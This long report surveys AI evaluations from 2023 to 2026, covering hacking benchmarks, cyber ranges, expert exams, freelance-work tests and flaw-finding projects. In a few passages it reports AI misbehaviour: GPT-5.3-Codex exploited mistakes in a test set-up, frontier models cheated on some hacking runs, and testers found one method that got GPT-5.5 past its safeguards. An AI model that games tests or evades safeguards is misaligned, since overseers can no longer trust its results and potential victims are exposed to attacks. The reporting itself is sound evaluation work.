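Most of these results came from isolated tasks, which was a reason for caution at the end of 2025. An agent solving a puzzle knows that a flaw exists and roughly where to look, while an intruder has to decide what to attack, recover from mistakes and use each success to reach the next machine. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that each puzzle typically tests a single skill, but argued that well-chosen puzzles were still a useful proxy for real hacking.

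CVE-Bench provided some evidence for the cautious view. Zhu and colleagues tried the agent design from Cybench on their web applications, and it solved only 2.5% of the tasks in the one-day setting, even with five attempts. On Cybench, the same design with GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of the tasks in one attempt. The design suited tasks with a clear target and did badly when the agent had to explore. However, other agent designs did considerably better on CVE-Bench with the same model, so part of the gap came from the software around the model and could close without any improvement in the model.

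The first results from simulated networks (cyber ranges) were also a reason for caution. OpenAI introduced its own ranges in April 2025, and AISI included one in the Trends Report. AISI's range contained nine flags, which together made up a multi-step attack, and the report gave results for the first three. Models were getting better at obtaining the first, which was the easiest, but rarely obtained the second or third. AISI tested each flag separately, so the results don't show whether a model could have gone from one to the next.

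OpenAI's later results looked better, partly because a model passed a scenario if it succeeded in just one of 16 attempts. On the 15 scenarios in the February 2026 system card, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 60% and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80%. GPT-5.3-Codex initially passed two scenarios by exploiting mistakes in OpenAI's test set-up. After OpenAI corrected the mistakes, the model solved one of the two as intended and failed the other.

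OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" because of its puzzle, CVE-Bench and range results, but described this as a precaution. It considered good scores on all three necessary but not sufficient for that level of ability. Its ranges had fewer distractions than a working network and did not represent hardened targets, whose defences and monitoring could disrupt an intruder.

Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, found similar results in an outside evaluation. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at Irregular's network attack exercises and 72% of attempts at finding and exploiting flaws. But it completed none of the longer scenarios, which require an agent to plan over many stages and adapt when something goes wrong. Irregular concluded in its *Model Evaluation* that the model was strong on bounded tasks and weak at long-term planning.

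In February 2026, AI agents still did better on hacking puzzles than on complete attacks, at least with the scaffolds that evaluators were using. Later ranges tested this gap directly by requiring one agent to take an attack from an initial foothold to the final objective. Within months, Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's ranges, including The Last Ones. In May 2026, AISI said it was developing harder ranges and adding active defences, which those two lacked.

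## 2023 to 2026: expert-level questions and expert-level work

AI models did well in expert exams long before they could do much expert work, just as they solved hacking puzzles before they could carry out whole attacks. Models released by October 2025 scored up to 60% higher than people with doctorates on AISI's biology questions. That same month, the best agent in a test built from real freelance projects produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Evaluators started with exams because they are easy to mark. As scores approached the maximum, evaluators wrote harder exams and began testing models on practical tasks and whole jobs.

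### Exams written by experts

David Rein and colleagues at New York University released GPQA in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who held doctorates or were working towards them. Other experts checked each question, and then skilled people from different fields tried to answer it with unrestricted web access. The experts got 65% right in their own subjects. The outsiders spent over half an hour on a typical question and got 34% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 39% at best.

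By the end of 2025, leading models scored above 90% on a subset of 198 GPQA questions that experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had not. They therefore miss fewer than 20 questions, some of which may have incorrect reference answers, so GPQA now barely distinguishes the best models.

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, created an exam meant to last longer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. A $500,000 prize fund included $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions. Contributors first tested their questions on several frontier models, and only questions the models failed went forward. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which reviewers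 with graduate degrees then cut and refined.

The first scores, in January 2025, ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. These scores make the models look worse than they were, because the organisers had removed questions that models could answer. Models of that generation were therefore bound to score near zero. There is also no overall expert score for comparison, since nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects.

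Phan and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was in its answers. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 73 to 89 percentage points. A model that said it was 90% sure but was right about one time in ten would have a gap of about 80 points. The screening exaggerates this gap too, because it selected questions that models got wrong. Still, a person relying on those answers would have had little warning of which ones to distrust.

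Phan and colleagues thought that models might pass 50% on the exam by the end of 2025. In February 2026, *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper about a different reasoning test, reported a top score of about 38% on the exam's public leaderboard. The exam therefore stayed difficult somewhat longer than its creators had feared, unlike Cybench, which stopped being a useful test sooner than its creators had hoped. The 38% predates Mythos Preview and later models, and scores in late 2026 are presumably well above it.

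Phan and colleagues wrote that a perfect score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself show that a model could do research. AI systems have since demonstrated that ability by solving open problems in mathematics.

### From knowing to helping in a laboratory

AISI's chemistry and biology questions are open-ended, so a model cannot guess from a list of options. In 2022, models scored roughly 23% on biology, about 40% below the biologists' score of 38%. They overtook the biologists in 2024, and by 2025 the best model reached about 61%. In chemistry, models were catching up with the chemists' 48%. AISI made the questions difficult on purpose, and each set covers a whole discipline, so any specialist has to answer questions outside their own field. Part of the models' advantage is therefore breadth, which matters less to a scientist who has worked on one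 problem for years.

AISI then tested whether models could write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI judges scored each protocol out of ten, and a score below five meant it lacked at least one essential component. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI had some of them checked in a laboratory. A model writes a protocol in seconds, while an expert takes several hours.

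In a related study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols with either a frontier model or the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This odds ratio is larger than the ratio of success rates. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the model group's success rate would be about 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

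Models also became better than experts at advising on experiments that had gone wrong. On troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. One model beat them in mid-2024, and every frontier model that AISI tested did so by late 2025. The best model scored almost 90% higher than the experts. On three sets of questions that included photographs, experts scored between 42% and 64%, and models did not beat them until mid-2025.

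These results cover only written advice. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that novices with access to a model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though persistence may explain both their heavier use and their success. On a multi-stage design task, models could find the information they needed but struggled to assemble it correctly from start to finish. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support of a researcher with a doctorate.

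### Real projects, judged as a client would

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI also built a test of paid work, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had completed before selling them to the team as samples. The projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, computer games, audio editing and data analysis. The freelancers reported an average of 29 hours and $633 per project, although half the projects took under 12 hours and half cost $200 or less.

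An agent receives the client's brief and the input files. Three people, each taking the point of view of a reasonable client, then separately compare its work with the freelancer's for up to 20 minutes. The agent succeeds if a majority judge that its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that the client would accept it as the finished job. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

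The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, but two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²), because both would reject nearly everything. The agreement rate will be more informative now that agents pass often enough for judges to disagree, and Mazeika and colleagues expected the rate to fall.

In October 2025, the best of six agents, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. The worst succeeded on 0.8%, or about four fewer. The evaluators found poor quality in nearly half of the agents' submissions, missing parts in over a third, and corrupted files in 18%. Some agents delivered 8 seconds of video when the client wanted 8 minutes. The agents succeeded mostly on projects involving sound, images, writing and charts that needed only code.

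Scores then rose quickly. The mid-2026 figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
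| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of this rise came from better working conditions. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. The models also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, even though it had more time and software than the first agents. Fable 5 later scored nearly twice as much as Opus 4.8 in the same set-up, though its spending cap was $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run. For comparison, the median project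 had cost $200 when a human did it.

Human judging is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. On two newer models, it passed more than twice as much work as the human judges did (17.9% compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8), though it still ranked the models nearly correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and malformed. Detecting this requires opening the 3D file and looking around in it, which AI judges do badly for the same reason that AI workers do. AISI's laboratory tests also rely on AI judges. Those judges mark text, which is easier, but AISI says that checking them is still a large part of its work.

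The results also don't fit the time-horizon method, which assumes that tasks become harder for AI as they take humans longer. Models did not succeed less often on projects that took the freelancer more hours. They could finish some digital art or coding projects in minutes when a person would need hours, but they failed at jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music. An automation rate of 41% therefore can't be converted into a time horizon in hours.

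### How SWE-bench Verified failed

Software work seemed possible to grade without human judges, because programmers already write automatic tests for their code. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code from before the problem was repaired. It has to fix the problem without seeing the tests, and succeeds if its code passes all of them.

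Many of the original tasks were faulty, so in 2024 OpenAI had experienced programmers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each task, and kept 500. Developers came to routinely report scores on the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, when they announced new models. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to faulty tasks.

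OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem report, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for repairs that the report had not requested.

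About 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, are faulty. A model that failed only these would score about 84%, three points above the best score at the time. The earlier review had missed many of these faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives a previous error-rate estimate of 5 to 10%.

OpenAI found a second fault when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the problem report left out. The model knew about the setting from the software's published release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the report for some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to do so.

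This doesn't establish how many points the leaked solutions were worth, although OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen. Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, but leaks raise them because a model that remembers the answer can pass even those tests. Near the top of the scale, a gain of a few points could therefore mean better programming or better recall, and readers can't tell which from the score. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks.

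### Would the maintainer accept it?

Passing a test is also a low standard for professional code. Maintainers reject working changes that duplicate existing code, ignore the project's conventions or fix a bug in one place and leave it in another. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark around maintainers' judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode*, which presented the first version, describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and defined what they would accept, taking more than 40 hours per task. The benchmark's graders combine automatic tests with written criteria. Cognition reports that these graders accept bad solutions at a rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

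The second version, released in October 2026, has larger tasks that deliberately specify less. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) contrasts it with Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, where one task lists the exact interface, the features to leave out and the required speed. FrontierCode's requests are looser, and the agent has to infer the rest from the surrounding code. Some criteria are blocking, which means that a solution that fails any of them scores zero. The final score is a weighted total of the criteria, so a score of 45% does not mean that maintainers would accept 45% of the changes.

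Claude Opus 5.5 led the first results with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November. Version 2.0 separates models better than version 1.1 did. Eight models that scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. Cognition has a commercial interest in such rankings, but its model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth.

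Cognition had also learnt from the trouble with answer keys. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, because reviewers kept finding flaws in the originals. As a result, remembering the original probably also helps less, but the tasks still come from public projects, so leaks remain possible. *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes a version with only 132 tasks, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

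Results in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) show how badly a benchmark can mislead once models score near its maximum. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-2 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were nearly tied, at 92.8% and 91.4%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

### From a score to a job

Newer models have generally done better on both exams and freelance work, so exam scores are of some use in judging ability at work. But they don't show how much paid work a model can do at the time. In autumn 2025, someone who knew only that models outscored people with doctorates would have guessed far too high on the Remote Labor Index. The freelance results rose steeply only in 2026, more than two years after models first beat the biologists on AISI's questions. That rise also showed that it was wrong to conclude from the earlier 2.5% that freelance work was safe for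 a long time.

Even tests of work predict each other poorly. Brand and Burnham compared three of them in February 2026:

| Test | Tasks | Average human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | 4% |

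Opus 4.6 had the best score on both of the two lower-scoring benchmarks, so the gap between 30% and 4% does not come from comparing different models. The scoring methods differ, since APEX-Agents checks facts against a list while the other two compare AI work with a professional's. The kind of work also matters, because models were weaker with images, video and 3D files than with text, and in APEX-Agents they have to search through folders full of irrelevant documents.

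An exam removes most of these difficulties. The question contains what the candidate needs, the answer is short, and someone else grades it. Many of the freelance failures came from agents that could not check their own work and fix the mistakes, which an exam does not require. AISI also found almost no relation between models' scores on the GPQA exam and how well their safeguards resisted attacks. Differences in the scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

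The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and all three work tests give the agent one set of instructions and one chance to deliver. Mazeika and colleagues note that an agent could complete every project in the index and still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded. Brand and Burnham expect that agents with very high scores would change these professions the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

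## Spring 2026: AI models complete a simulated attack on a company

Until April 2026, no AI model had completed a whole attack on either of the two cyber ranges that AISI used to test frontier models. By mid-May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed both and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed one. Both models were also far better than their predecessors at turning known software flaws into working attacks. AISI could no longer reliably measure the pace of progress, because the new models failed too few of its test tasks.

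### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, has about 20 machines in four separate sections. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The agent starts inside the network, faces no defenders or security software, and isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The designers also made sure that the attack can be completed, which may not be possible on a real network.

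Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps across its ten attempts. The three complete runs account for 96 of them, so the other seven attempts averaged just under 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The main difference was that some of Mythos Preview's attempts got past the points where earlier models had stalled.

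On AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* presented this uncertainty as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", but AISI had not tested the model on such a network.

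David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, told Axios that evaluators were measuring "the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities". He wants tests to resemble working company systems and to record how much effort an attack takes. Armadin sells that kind of testing, using AI agents to attack its customers' systems, but AISI agreed that the tests lacked defences and later built a hardened range, Zero Energy.

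AISI paid about $85 for a full 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had indicated that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that price, a run would cost roughly $425. With three successes in ten runs, each completed attack would cost about $1,400, or less if successful runs stop before using all their tokens. This is probably cheaper than 20 hours of an expert's time.

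### GPT-5.5 and a newer Mythos Preview

GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first evaluation, summarised in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI gave the result as 3 of 10, a small difference given so few attempts.

The first evaluation also compared four models on expert-level tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 68.6% (slightly below the 73% that AISI had published in April), GPT-5.4 in 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 48.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the gap between the top two is within the margin of error. All four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts per model, perhaps five at each of 21 tasks. If that was the total, GPT-5.5 succeeded three more times than Mythos Preview and 20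 more times than GPT-5.4.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery. The earlier checkpoint had failed on Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

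| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Each checkpoint had only ten attempts, so the rise from three completions to six could easily be luck. Cooling Tower adds some evidence of a real improvement, because the newer checkpoint had all three of the successes in 20 attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally good, three successes would all go to the newer one only about one time in ten.

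A small improvement could have had this effect. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and a single failure ended the run, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

Cheating is another reason to treat the scores as approximate, because a test can overstate a model's ability if evaluators miss runs in which it cheated and count them as successes. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI found cheating in 7.8% of Mythos Preview's runs on hacking tests and 11.4% of GPT-5.5's.

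### From a known flaw to a working attack

A range tests many skills at once, so a better result doesn't show which skills improved. Two benchmarks published in May 2026 isolate one skill, exploit development. Both start from a known flaw and measure how much an agent can do with it.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 flaws from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the operating system's core) and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. An AI agent gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to run unauthorised code, and proves success by retrieving a secret piece of text. An AI judge checks that the attack used the intended flaw. The standard defences were off in the main experiment, and Wang and colleagues then repeated each success with them on.

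| Model | Successes with defences off | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, which is 17% of the whole set but about 27% of those that probably permit such an attack. The defences stopped 71% of its otherwise successful attacks and 82% of GPT-5.5's. They still help a great deal, but an attacker with many flaws to choose from needs only a few to work.

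Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often classed a flaw as unusable early on and stopped working on it. In a separate experiment with a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour, so the two-hour results understate what Mythos Preview could do.

The size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on the scoring rule. The main score excludes cases where an agent got in through a flaw other than the intended one. Including them makes the gap much smaller, with 226 successes for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was ahead on the Linux kernel, the hardest of the three categories, with 22 successes to 12. The conditions were not quite equal, because the Mythos Preview runs were done in collaboration with Anthropic and used an extra file of instructions.

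*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) sets a narrower and harder test, with 41 flaws in V8 and the browser engine's normal defences switched on. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working attack based on any one of them. The agent sees the official fix, which shows where the flaw was. The test scores its progress on a scale of 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. A program checks each ability, so no AI judge is needed.

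Mythos Preview reached the top on 18 of the 41 flaws. Eight publicly available models could nearly always reach the faulty code and often made the engine crash, but only GPT-5.5 reached the top, on one flaw, using OpenAI's own agent software. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results.

The two benchmarks agree more closely than their headline results suggest. The clearest difference between the models was in attacks on a well-protected browser engine, and it appears in both tests. On ExploitGym's V8 flaws with defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded 17 times and GPT-5.5 three times.

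The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* calls building such attacks one of the few remaining barriers to widespread automated cyberattacks. That seems too strong, because both benchmarks give the agent a known flaw and a target it can attack repeatedly. A criminal also has to find a victim who hasn't patched the flaw and avoid being noticed.

The safeguards on public models are another barrier, but the evidence that they work is mixed. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, they blocked every attempt under ordinary prompting. However, AISI's specialists found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

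### How fast hacking ability was growing

Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7, measured from late 2024 onwards. If a horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If that doubled every 8 months, it would reach about 45 minutes after one year (16 × 2^(12/8)) and about two hours after two. If it doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach about 94 minutes after one year (16 × 2^(12/4.7)) and just over nine hours after two. If the faster rate held, a government that had prepared for the slower one would be badly underprepared after two years.

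The February estimate looked fairly solid. When AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks gave 4.2 months over the same period. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, an independent analysis on the forum LessWrong, used a different set of hacking tasks and found a doubling time of about five months.

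Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above both of AISI's trend lines. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tests couldn't settle the question because the two models almost never failed the six longest tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. The results therefore set a rough minimum for the models' time horizons but barely limit how long they could be.

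Mythos Preview also fitted poorly with the time-horizon method's assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, because its failures were apparently on shorter tasks. It solved the six longest tasks every time with 2.5 million tokens, but in April it had failed about a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks, even with 50 million.

The cap of 2.5 million tokens also makes models look worse at long tasks than they are, because longer tasks need more tokens and are cut off first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, no model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about two hours to about 14. The 14-hour estimate is partly extrapolation, because it is longer than any task in the collection as AISI described it in May.

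Removing the cap would only have left AISI with fewer failures to measure. GPT-5.5 had already solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and without the cap it solved the sixth every time too.

The cap also affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a horizon that doubles every five months under the small budget would double about every three months under the large one.

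McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found the same kind of effect in mathematics and software engineering. They argue that evaluators should publish a curve of scores at different budgets. The low end indicates what someone with little money could get from a model, and the high end what a well-funded group could get. By this reasoning, the 4.7-month figure describes the speed of AI hacking progress only at one rather small budget.

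### Seven months ahead, and two models with one name

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since early 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier rate, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

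Epoch AI made some judgement calls in building the index. For instance, it scaled the ExploitGym scores as if only 65% of the flaws were usable, though any figure from 50% upwards gave similar results. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's own benchmark of flawed financial contracts. Its success on Cooling Tower didn't count because AISI had not published the average number of steps. The seven-month figure mainly reflects exploit development rather than the ability to find flaws.

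By June, people had been arguing for two months about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted on safety grounds. Some critics dismissed the restriction as a publicity move. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release.

The sceptics were partly right about the benchmarks, but the comparison mixed up two models that were both called Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that some evaluators had tested an early internal checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the organisations that received access on 7 April got a stronger one. McFadyen and colleagues confirm that AISI tested two checkpoints and that its first published evaluation covered the older one. AISI's April results, which looked similar to GPT-5.5's, therefore described a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners were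 already using.

Models already scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used for the comparison, so even a large difference in ability would barely have shown. This added to the confusion. ExploitGym and ExploitBench, on which models still scored well below the maximum, came out about a month later.

The lack of a catastrophe since GPT-5.5's release is a weaker argument against the hype. The public version had filters that the evaluators' version lacked, and a few weeks without a catastrophe don't establish what a model can do. Price is a better argument. XBOW, a company that tests its customers' security by attacking their systems, reported in its own evaluation that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. An attacker with a fixed budget might reasonably have preferred GPT-5.5, even though it scored lower.

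Mythos Preview's lead was short. By July, four publicly released models had finished The Last Ones, according to a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The two best did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* names OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as the models that came closest to completing the range on average. With their safeguards off, the leading American models now reached the top rung of ExploitBench on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, two more than Mythos Preview had in May.

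## 2025 to 2026: finding flaws in real software

Most hacking benchmarks start from a known flaw, so they give little evidence of how well AI finds new ones. Better evidence came from software that people use, first in a US government competition and then from companies that let AI models search their own code.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year competition to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. The organisers inserted flaws into real projects totalling 54 million lines of code, so they knew in advance what there was to find. Teams earned points for finding flaws, proving that they existed and repairing them, and for speed and accuracy. The rules prohibited human help, according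 to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Some accounts give lower percentages for the final because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. A flaw counts as found if any system found it, so a single system probably found fewer.

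The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and wrote repairs for 11 of them. Nobody knows how many real flaws they missed. The main advantage of planting flaws is that the organisers can count how many the systems missed, which in this case was nine.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, counting finding a flaw and repairing it as separate tasks. This figure probably covers only the language models. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, with $82,000 spent on language models and the rest on other computing. At $152 each, the total would pay for more than 2,300 successes, which is implausibly many for seven teams and 63 planted flaws, while the $82,000 would pay for about 540. Total spending comes to roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws the teams found, although much of it paid for seven teams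 to search the same code. Companies that reward outsiders for reporting flaws pay from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to try their systems on important software. The finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities when this work ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Anthropic announced a much larger effort the following month.

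### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, together with its model Mythos Preview. It expected other developers to have equally capable models before long, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in their software first. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners with access to the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and a public report within 90 days. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations.

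According to the announcement, Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD. The model also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. These cases show that the model can find flaws that people and older tools missed for years, but not how often it does so or whether another AI model would have missed them.

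Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) followed on 22 May. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, an average of around 200 each. Several partners gave details:

- Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.
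- Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff considered the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers.
- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times as many fixes as usual into its latest release.

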